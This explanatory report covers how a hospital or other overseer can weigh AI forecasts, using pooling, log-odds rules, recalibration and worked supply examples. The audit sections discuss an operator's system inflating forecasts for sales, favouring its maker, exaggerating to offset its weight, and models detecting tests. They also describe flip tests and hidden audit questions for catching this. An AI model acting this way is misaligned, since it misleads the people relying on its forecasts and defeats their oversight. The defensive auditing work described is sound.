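A conditional question is about how likely an event is if something else happens, while a causal question is about how likely the event would be if someone made that other thing happen. Decisions usually depend on the causal answer, and the conditional answer can support the opposite choice.

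Suppose the anaesthetic supplier has production trouble in 10% of months. The hospital often hears rumours, so it orders early in 80% of the troubled months and in 10% of the others. The chance of a missed delivery is:

| | Hospital orders early | Hospital orders as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier in trouble | 30% | 50% |
| No trouble | 1% | 2% |

Ordering early helps in both rows. But deliveries fail in 15% of the months with early orders and only 3% of the others, because nearly half of the early orders come in troubled months. A system that forecasts 15% and 3% is answering the conditional question correctly and will earn a good record. The causal answer weights the rows by how often trouble occurs, which gives a failure rate of 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9% with an early order and 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8% without one. A hospital that mistook 15% and 3% for the causal answer would stop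 ordering early.

Alexander reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute think AI systems could make causal forecasts in much this way, by merging conditional forecasts for every combination of background factors. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to work through but easy for an AI system. At least one company is already trying something similar, but no studies have measured how well it works. The method fails if the system leaves out the factor that matters, which in this example is the supplier's trouble.

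A record on conditional questions is hard to build. If a condition comes true 10% of the time, an overseer has to ask 3,100 conditional questions to get 310 scored forecasts. Causal forecasts are even harder to score, because we never see what would have happened otherwise. Companies sell conditional forecasts anyway. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* explains that its system forecasts what happens if the condition is met and if it isn't together, to keep the two forecasts coherent, but coherent forecasts can still be wrong.

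About a year ago, the institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and didn't seem to fully understand the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement. They think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and wouldn't guess how it compares with an average smart person. A new benchmark should give a better answer in a few months.

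In Freeciv, researchers can get the missing outcomes by reloading a saved game and changing one thing. In the earlier experiment, Lee and colleagues switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave the civilisation 500 gold. All nine models they compared made better forecasts of the altered games when told about the change. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a placebo, a condition that changed nothing. The model's Brier score was 0.165 with the placebo and 0.169 without a condition, but 0.360 with the real change of government. It had trouble working out what a new government would do, rather than handling the word "if".

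In the later experiment, models forecast an event's probability, then forecast it again after being given one true fact about the rest of the game. When the fact changed the event's probability by more than five percentage points, models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they adjusted by the wrong amount, so on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. The average squared gap between the new forecasts and the true probabilities was 0.119. A baseline that ignored the fact and used frequencies from other games had a gap of 0.064, and no model beat it.

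Most of this error came from poor initial forecasts rather than from conditional reasoning, because someone who knew the event's original probability and ignored the new fact would have had a gap of only 0.015. The models did better on vaccination in the simulated epidemic, where all 23 with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Vaccines are probably easier because their effects follow well-known equations.

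In these experiments, a model's record on plain questions carried over only partly to conditional ones. The correlation between models' rankings on the two kinds of question was 0.60 in the epidemic and 0.35 in Freeciv (for events with middling probabilities). The models had no search tools, and the later experiment mostly used their lowest reasoning settings, so specialised systems may do better.

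### Forecasts of AI progress

Skilled forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI went on to achieve on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while AI experts gave 24.6%. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems.

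Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that many forecasts were too low. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem of Millennium difficulty until about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. The leaders of AI companies made the most accurate forecasts, although they were a little too optimistic.

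Some of the experts Alexander consulted deny that there is a special problem. One argument for their view is that the misses aren't independent, since a single surprise about the pace of AI would make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. The superforecasters gave the four results in the 2022 tournament probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000. If they all depended on one underlying trend, it could be as high as 2.3%, or 1 in 43. The tournament's participants also made mistakes in the other direction, and were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now.

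This argument works well for any one year's forecasts but less well for the whole series. Forecasters in 2022, 2025 and 2026 had seen the earlier surprises and still guessed too low. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that estimates of when AI will match people at most valuable work have also moved earlier across several forecasting methods. Forecasters who keep revising in the same direction are probably reacting too slowly. An AI system's good record on elections and inflation deserves less weight on questions about AI capabilities, at least until the system has a separate record on those.

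### Partial pooling

An overseer often has a long record in one domain and a few results in another. Using only the new results would waste the old record, while ignoring them would assume that skill carries over perfectly. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two:

estimated edge = old edge + k × (new edge − old edge)

where k = spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

The spread is the standard deviation of the difference between a forecaster's true edge in one domain and its true edge in the other. The calculation is the same as for shrinking a leaderboard winner's score towards the group average, except that the forecaster's score in a new domain moves towards its own score elsewhere.

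Suppose an AI system has an edge of 0.03 over the market in a well-tested domain and −0.01 on its first ten questions in a new one. If the noise is 0.15 per question, the standard error of the new result is 0.15/√10 = 0.047. If edges vary across domains with a standard deviation of 0.02, the weight on the new result, k, is 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.00225) = 0.15. The best estimate of the edge in the new domain is 0.03 − 0.15 × 0.04 = 0.024, close to the old edge because ten questions are too few to show much. If the system still had an edge of −0.01 after 100 questions, the estimate would fall to 0.004.

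The answer depends heavily on the assumed spread:

| Assumed spread | Weight on the ten new results (k) | Estimated edge | Chance that the true edge is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 0.028 | over 99% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 0.024 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 53% | 0.009 | 60% |
| 0.10 | 82% | −0.003 | 48% |

The overseer needs data from several domains to tell which row is right, because the long record in the first domain and the ten new results are not enough. Suppose the system has answered 400 questions in each of five domains, with edges of 0.06, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0. The variance of these edges is 0.0005, of which about 0.00006 is noise, so the estimated spread is √0.00044, or 0.021. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five domains. The true spread could easily be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.06, which would put the estimated edge in the new domain anywhere from 0.028 down to 0.005.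 Data on how other AI systems' edges vary between domains would help narrow the range.

If a developer advertises only its best domain, the old edge is too high a starting point, and the overseer should start from the average across all tested domains. The spread should also be larger for bigger changes, such as from plain to causal questions or from three-month to ten-year forecasts.

It is best to choose the spread before seeing the forecast. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports two AI systems' forecasts for a US–China treaty to slow down AI, a cause its author supports. The systems gave the treaty chances of 1% and 2.2%, and he decided the question was probably outside what such systems are good at. He may be right, but he admits it looks bad to reject the first forecast that seriously challenged his views.

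### New versions of the forecaster

A track record applies to the whole system that produced the forecasts, including the base model, its search tools, its prompts and the code that combines its answers. Changing any of these can change the system's performance. Metaculus has estimated that good tools and code around a model are worth about nine months of progress in the model itself. Small details can matter too. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the feature most strongly associated with better scores among winning bots in autumn 2025 was a limit on how high or low a forecast could go.

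Changes to prompts usually matter less. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many prompts and found only one with a significant effect after correcting for the number of tests. That prompt, written by a superforecaster, made the forecasts worse. The information in a prompt can matter much more than the wording, as ForecastBench found when it gave models the market price. The hospital has no market price to supply for questions about its deliveries, so a record earned with such prices is weak evidence of how well a system will forecast there.

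A company's name is a poor guide to how well its bots will forecast. Preseen's bot Chestnut came third in the spring Metaculus Cup but was about 40th partway through the summer, while Laertes, another Preseen bot, was in the top ten both times. Luck may explain much of that difference. A system can also change while its name stays the same. FutureSearch says it did most of the work behind its live rankings on a benchmark of resolved questions. A company that works this way could improve its system many times in the period it takes to build a single live record.

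Newer models are usually better overall, but not always at forecasting. GPT-5 scores higher than the older o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (150.0 to 147.1), yet o3 had the higher combined forecasting score from the three simulations. A poor record can also become outdated. In 2025 de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with top human forecasters on social and political questions, but a year later he thought they were close.

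The old version's edge can therefore serve as a starting estimate of its successor's edge, but not as a proven result. Partial pooling works here as well, with the typical effect of past upgrades as the spread around that estimate. The spread should be small if the developer has changed only a few words in the prompt, and larger if it has replaced the base model. For a completely different system from the same company, the old edge should count for very little.

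The overseer can learn much more by running the old and new versions on the same questions. It can compare their forecasts the same day, before any of the questions resolve. If the old version is well calibrated and the new one differs from it only by random noise, the change worsens the expected Brier score by the average squared gap between their forecasts. A typical gap of 5 percentage points worsens the score by 0.0025, which is tolerable. A gap of 15 points adds 0.0225, which is more than enough to cancel an advantage of 0.02. A gap that large may instead arise because the new version is more accurate, but it is still a reason to wait for outcomes before applying the old version's record to the new one.

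Giving both versions the same questions also makes the outcomes more informative, because luck affects both scores in nearly the same way. When events have close to even odds and the two versions' forecasts differ by 5 percentage points, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.05 per question. By the sample-size formula, around 155 independent questions are enough to rule out a drop of 0.01 with 80% power if the new version is as good as the old one. Detecting a change of that size by comparing the new version with the market would take about 1,400 questions at the higher noise level of 0.15.

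Both versions need the same search results, and the questions should have opened after both models finished training. A forecast from FutureSearch's system cost $8 in July, and at that price running both versions on 155 questions would cost about $2,500. Keeping the old version available may be harder, since developers often retire models soon after replacing them. A hospital that wants this comparison should write a few months of access to both versions into its contract.

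## How should an overseer set reliance on an AI forecast?

An overseer should treat an AI forecast as evidence and move its own estimate part of the way towards it. A convenient way to do this is in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. With weight w on the forecast, the rule is

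log-odds of result = (1 − w) × log-odds of own estimate + w × log-odds of forecast

Suppose the overseer's own forecast would have been 30%, the AI system's forecast is 7% and w is one half. The log-odds are −0.85 and −2.59. The midpoint is −1.72, which is a probability of about 15%. A plain average of the two probabilities would be 18.5%.

Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds differ most for rare events. The plain average of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%, so the lower estimate has little effect, while averaging the log-odds gives about 1%. But with log-odds, a forecast of 0% makes the result 0% if it has any weight at all. An overseer should first replace a 0% forecast with the lowest probability that the system's record can support.

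*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) proposes multiplying the odds instead of averaging their logarithms. In the example, this gives 3%, which is lower than either estimate. *Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg) discusses a result that multiplying effectively adds the other person's evidence to your own when the opinions are about objective chances.

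Like extremising, multiplying produces too extreme a forecast when the evidence overlaps. If the overseer's 30% is just the base rate, and the AI system started from the same base rate before reading the news, the right answer is the system's 7%. The best weight therefore depends on both the system's skill and what the overseer knows that the system doesn't.

### Correcting over- and underconfidence

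Before weighting a forecast, the overseer should correct any systematic over- or underconfidence. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits a straight line in log-odds to past forecasts and outcomes:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

A slope b below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence, and a slope above 1 pushes them away from 50%. The constant a corrects a general lean towards yes or no. Suppose events the system forecasts at 7% happen 12% of the time, and events it forecasts at 93% happen 88% of the time. Then a is zero and b is 0.77. The overseer who started at 30% should now move to 19% instead of 15%.

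*AI forecasting in 2026* cites a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions in which Platt scaling improved a language model's Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. That is a worthwhile gain, but the slope fitted in a backtest can be too steep for live questions, because a model that has partly memorised the outcomes will be right more often than its cautious probabilities imply. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a specialised forecasting system, adds that this kind of correction helps only when the original forecast is on the right side of 50%.

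### Fitting the weight

To fit the weight w, the overseer needs past questions on which it wrote down its own estimate before seeing the system's. It can then try values from 0 to 1 and keep the one with the best average log score on those questions.

A logistic regression is more flexible because it fits a separate weight for each set of estimates. The two weights can add up to more than 1, which extremises the result, pushing it away from 50%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, for a similar kind of average, a small push of this kind is more likely to help than to hurt.

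Short records give very imprecise weights. If the two estimates are typically as far apart as 30% and 7%, the fitted weight has a standard error of about 0.3 after 30 questions and 0.1 after about 260. If they are typically as close as 30% and 25%, reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes nearly 900 questions, although the weight matters much less in that case. An overseer with a short record should start from a default weight, such as one half, and use partial pooling so that the record moves it only a little.

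### From a probability to a decision

A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above C/L. The overseer needs to decide precisely how much weight to give the forecast only if C/L lies between its own estimate and the forecast.

Suppose a hospital buys an antibiotic from a new supplier. The purchasing manager puts the chance of a missed delivery at 30%, the AI system estimates 7%, and back-up stock costs $10,000. If a shortage would cost $200,000, the stock is worth buying when the chance of a missed delivery is above 5%. Both estimates are above 5%, so the hospital should buy the stock whatever weight it gives the system's forecast.

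If a shortage would cost only $50,000, the threshold is 20% and the decision depends on the weight. The hospital should buy if w is below 0.31 and go without if it is higher. At a weight of one half, the chance of a shortage is 15% and the expected loss is $7,600, so the hospital should go without. Neither mistake is very expensive. If the manager is right, going without costs $5,000 more on average than buying, and if the system is right, buying costs $6,500 more on average than going without.

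The same system deserves much less trust when it forecasts that a disaster is too unlikely to worry about. Suppose a failure of the hospital's oxygen supply would cost $100 million and a second tank costs $100,000, so the threshold for buying it is 0.1%. The system puts the chance of failure at 0.05%, which suggests not buying the tank. If the real chance is 1%, skipping the tank costs $900,000 on average. Yet the error worsens the system's expected Brier score by only 0.00009, so a system with an excellent average score could make such errors regularly.

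A record long enough to support the forecast is also hard to get. To be 95% confident that the real failure rate is below 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 comparable cases without a failure.

The hospital also has to allow for the chance that the system has misunderstood the question or missed something important. Suppose that chance is 2%, and that the probability of a failure would be 10% if it had. The overall probability then rises from 0.05% to about 0.25%, so the hospital should buy the tank. The same doubt would hardly change the 15% probability for the antibiotic.

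In this case, the hospital needs less trust in the system to act on a warning than to act on a reassurance. If the hospital's own estimate were 0.05% and the system forecast 1%, giving the system's forecast a weight of one quarter would be enough to justify the tank.

### How people use AI advice

People who weigh AI advice by feel can trust it too little or too much. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) summarises two earlier findings. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans. Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people in other settings prefer advice from algorithms. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, significantly more often than they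 followed incorrect advice.

In other experiments, people trusted AI too much, especially when they didn't learn whether its advice was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which people answered 30 reasoning questions and then got advice on five of them. In the first, 123 students discussed the questions with a language model that argued for the correct answer all of the time, half of the time or never. When students saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with a helpful assistant 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they went along with the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time.

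Participants answering puzzles generally had high trust in the AI at the start, and their trust fell only when they saw mistakes. This is worrying for forecasting, because an overseer who asks about next year gets no feedback for a year. However, a professional with a budget at stake may be more careful than someone answering puzzles.

People may also adjust most to an AI's answer in cases that call for little adjustment. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21, before and after an AI said whether the person was more likely to be over 21 or not. On average, people moved 7 percentage points towards the AI's answer. They moved furthest when it contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of. Under Bayes' rule, a signal of fixed strength should move such beliefs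 least. For example, a signal that doubles the odds raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but raises 2% only to about 4%. The AI gave no probabilities, so an overseer might avoid some of this problem by asking for one.

AI assistance usually makes people more accurate. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people forecast six quantities, such as an exchange rate and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea, about five weeks ahead. Those who could consult GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt on good forecasting had 24% less error than a control group whose weaker chatbot gave no forecasts. People using a version prompted to be overconfident and neglect base rates had 28% less error than the controls.

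The biased assistant's apparent lead depended on one question about Bitcoin. Without that question, the reductions were about 40% for the good assistant and 30% for the biased one. The biased assistant still helped even though its own forecast of sea arrivals was 5.7 times the actual number, so people evidently didn't just copy its answers.

A person with an AI can do worse than the AI alone. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered 55% of questions correctly alone and 71% after talking to GPT-3.5, which scored 75% by itself. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right but had no significant effect when the AI was wrong, so people added little where the AI most needed correcting.

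How people use the AI may explain some of these differences. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, had 77 people forecast live Polymarket questions, some with an AI and some without, then sorted the AI users by how they had worked with it.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
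| Used the AI to check a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

People who used the AI to check a guess did worse than someone who always answers 50%, probably because they took its answer as confirmation and became overconfident. But this group had only nine people, and Ming didn't randomly assign how people used the AI. The nine who reasoned with the AI also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so telling everyone to reason with it might not produce the same results.

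The safest procedure is probably for an overseer to write down its own estimate and choose the AI forecast's weight before seeing the forecast, then apply the formula. People should be able to override the result, but should record a reason and a new probability. The overseer can then score the overrides to find out whether they help.

### Audits and second opinions

The best test of an operator with an outside interest is a set of questions that look profitable to lie about but aren't. Suppose the hospital asks its AI system about 100 drug deliveries for which it has already decided whether to buy back-up stock. The operator, who sells such stock, doesn't know this. If the system says 7% each time and is accurate, about seven deliveries will fail. If the real rate is 2%, there is a two-thirds chance that two or fewer will fail, which would happen less than 3% of the time with an accurate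 7%. (This assumes that the deliveries are independent.)

The audit can't show whether the operator is lying or the system is badly calibrated, but the hospital can correct the forecasts in either case. The hospital should mix the audit questions with the ones that matter and word them the same way, because models can often detect when someone is testing them.

A quicker test doesn't need any outcomes. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), which proposes tools to help people judge what to trust, suggests "flip tests" for AI systems. The tester changes which organisation is involved, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the answers favour the system's maker. The hospital could ask about the same delivery twice, saying once that it would buy stock from the operator and once that it would buy from a rival. If the forecasts are consistently higher when the operator would make the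 sale, the system appears to favour the operator.

An overseer can also compare the forecast with one from a system built on a different model. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes forecasts of whether respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on the wording. This agreement is reassuring, but all three could have relied on the same evidence. Spiro found an error correlation of 0.77 between models, which means two forecasts carry only as much information as 1.13 independent ones. A large disagreement would be more informative, because at least one forecast would have to be badly wrong.

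Using different models may have other benefits. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts relied too much on an AI when they saw its verdict with its evidence and reasoning. Seeing two AI outputs with opposing verdicts seemed to reduce this overreliance.

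Where a good market exists, the overseer can use the price in place of its own estimate in the log-odds rule, then fit a weight for the AI system. That weight will often be close to zero, since the Vaticinus preprint found that frontier models add almost nothing to the price. *AIA Forecaster*, however, found that its system added some information to liquid markets, even though it was less accurate than they were.

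All of these records depend on someone judging the outcomes fairly. Habib (2026), in *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, reports that World Monitor, a company that produces AI forecasts of world events, published its own scores, including unflattering ones. An audit in October found that its scoring program had recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored some at a later probability than the one first published. World Monitor withdrew the figures. These look like honest mistakes, but an operator who wanted to cheat could do much worse, so the overseer should have someone other than the operator judge the outcomes and calculate the scores.

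### Reliability by topic

Forethought also proposes a tool that would track how reliable public figures and organisations are on each topic. It would collect their past statements, pick out and date specific claims, and sort these into facts, predictions and promises. A language model would then check the facts against primary sources, the predictions against what happened and the promises against what the person did. Users could see that someone is reliable on one topic but regularly overpromises on another. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

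The proposal is mainly about pundits, politicians and companies, but it would be easier to apply to AI forecasters, whose predictions already come with probabilities and deadlines. The proposal would have helped an overseer notice, for example, that people who forecast elections well were too cautious in their forecasts about AI.

Forethought expects people to game the ratings by making only boring claims or deleting claims that later look wrong, so it suggests also tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes theirs. It would score vague claims by averaging over plausible interpretations, and users could choose which sources to trust on controversial ones.

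Small samples are a bigger problem for a forecaster's ratings. A system with 400 resolved forecasts on 20 topics averages only 20 per topic, so each topic's rating should give heavy weight to the overall record. A different model should score the forecasts, since the one that made them might misread the evidence the same way again.

### Bright Line Watch

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, already publishes AI forecasts beside those of human experts. The group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares forecasts of events such as the suspension of habeas corpus. The forecasts come from a July survey of 568 political scientists, the Metaculus community and AI systems from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. The experts have been too pessimistic in the past, so the group also publishes a version of their forecasts recalibrated on earlier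 outcomes.

The forecasts sometimes differ a lot. The recalibrated experts gave a 14% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede after the 2026 elections. Metaculus gave 17%, and the AI systems gave 26–42%.

Some of the largest disagreements were about whether an event had already happened. Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post by the end of 2026. Preseen gave 100% and FutureSearch gave 99%, because a former vice admiral, Nancy Lacore, had filed in January to run for Congress. Metaculus then resolved the question as "yes". FutureSearch's evidence settled a second question in the same way, and evidence from both companies led Metaculus to annul a third.

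The AI systems weren't always right about such things. On four other questions, at least one system gave a high probability based on evidence that Bright Line Watch considered insufficient. For example, Preseen gave a 98% chance that a state would lose its law against abusive lawsuits over public speech, while Metaculus gave 3%.

The correlation between Metaculus' forecasts and the median AI forecast was only 0.30 for 2025–2026, but 0.88 for 2027–2028, when no event could have happened yet. An overseer who sees a huge gap between two forecasts should therefore first check whether the event has already happened and whether both forecasters read the question the same way.

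Bright Line Watch's companion page, *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), shows each system's reasoning and keeps resolved and annulled questions visible. Publishing the reasoning has already exposed one error, in which FutureSearch's system failed to assume that a condition had been met. The page also dates the forecasts, which range from 16 June for Mantic to 11 August for Metaculus. Later forecasters had more information, so comparing their scores directly would be unfair. It is also too early to compare full records, because most of the 2025–2026 questions can't resolve as "no" until the end of December.

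### A worked case

The hospital group still has to decide whether to buy back-up anaesthetic, with a threshold of 5%. The purchasing manager writes down 2% before seeing the AI system's forecast, which is 7%. The threshold lies between the two, so the weight matters. With the log-odds rule, the hospital should buy if w is above 0.73. (The plain average used earlier gave 0.6.)

The system has only a short record with the hospital, 30 resolved questions about freight and energy prices. The weight that fits them best is 0.9, with a standard error of 0.3. Before seeing this record, the hospital would have guessed 0.5, give or take 0.2. It also expects the right weight for drug deliveries to differ from the right weight for prices by about 0.2. The record should therefore move the weight from 0.5 towards 0.9 by

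0.2² / (0.2² + 0.2² + 0.3²) = 24% of the distance

which gives a weight of 0.59 and a probability of 4.2%. Thirty forecasts are too few to fit a recalibration as well, so the hospital leaves the 7% as it is. The expected loss from going without stock is about $8,500, compared with $10,000 for the stock, so the hospital shouldn't buy, but it is close.

Next, the hospital considers that the operator sells back-up stock. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the operator inflates forecasts to make sales. An operator who does this would always say at least 7%, while an honest system would say so for only one in ten deliveries like this one. The chance that the operator is inflating this forecast is then

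0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 53%

An inflated forecast provides no information about the delivery, so the hospital would go back to the manager's estimate of 2%. Averaging over the two possibilities gives 3.1%, which weakens the case for buying.

Lowering the weight would be a weaker defence. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser who knows how much weight its advice will get and exaggerates to compensate. At a weight of 0.59, the operator could get the hospital to the 5% threshold by saying 9%, while at 0.3 it would have to say 32%. The bigger lie is easier to catch and worsens the operator's score more, but a lower weight also wastes information if the operator is honest. The hospital should at least keep the weight secret. A stake wouldn't help much, because deterring such a small lie would take millions of dollars per Brier point.

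The hospital can learn more by checking the system's reasons. Suppose the system says that a factory making the active ingredient has closed for two weeks. The manager calls the supplier, who confirms the closure, and the manager then raises their own estimate from 2% to about 6%. Both estimates are now above 5%, so the hospital should buy the stock whatever weight it gives the system. The operator might have mentioned only the alarming facts, so the manager should also ask a second system, from a company that doesn't sell stock, for reasons to expect the delivery on time. If the supplier had shown that the factory was open and the second system had said 2%, the hospital should not have bought the stock.

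The hospital then records the manager's original 2%, the system's 7%, the revised 6% and the reason for the change. The carrier's delivery log later shows whether the anaesthetic arrived on time. One delivery provides almost no evidence of how much weight to give the system's forecasts, but the hospital orders dozens of drugs. If it asks for forecasts on all of them, it will have a useful record on deliveries within a few months.
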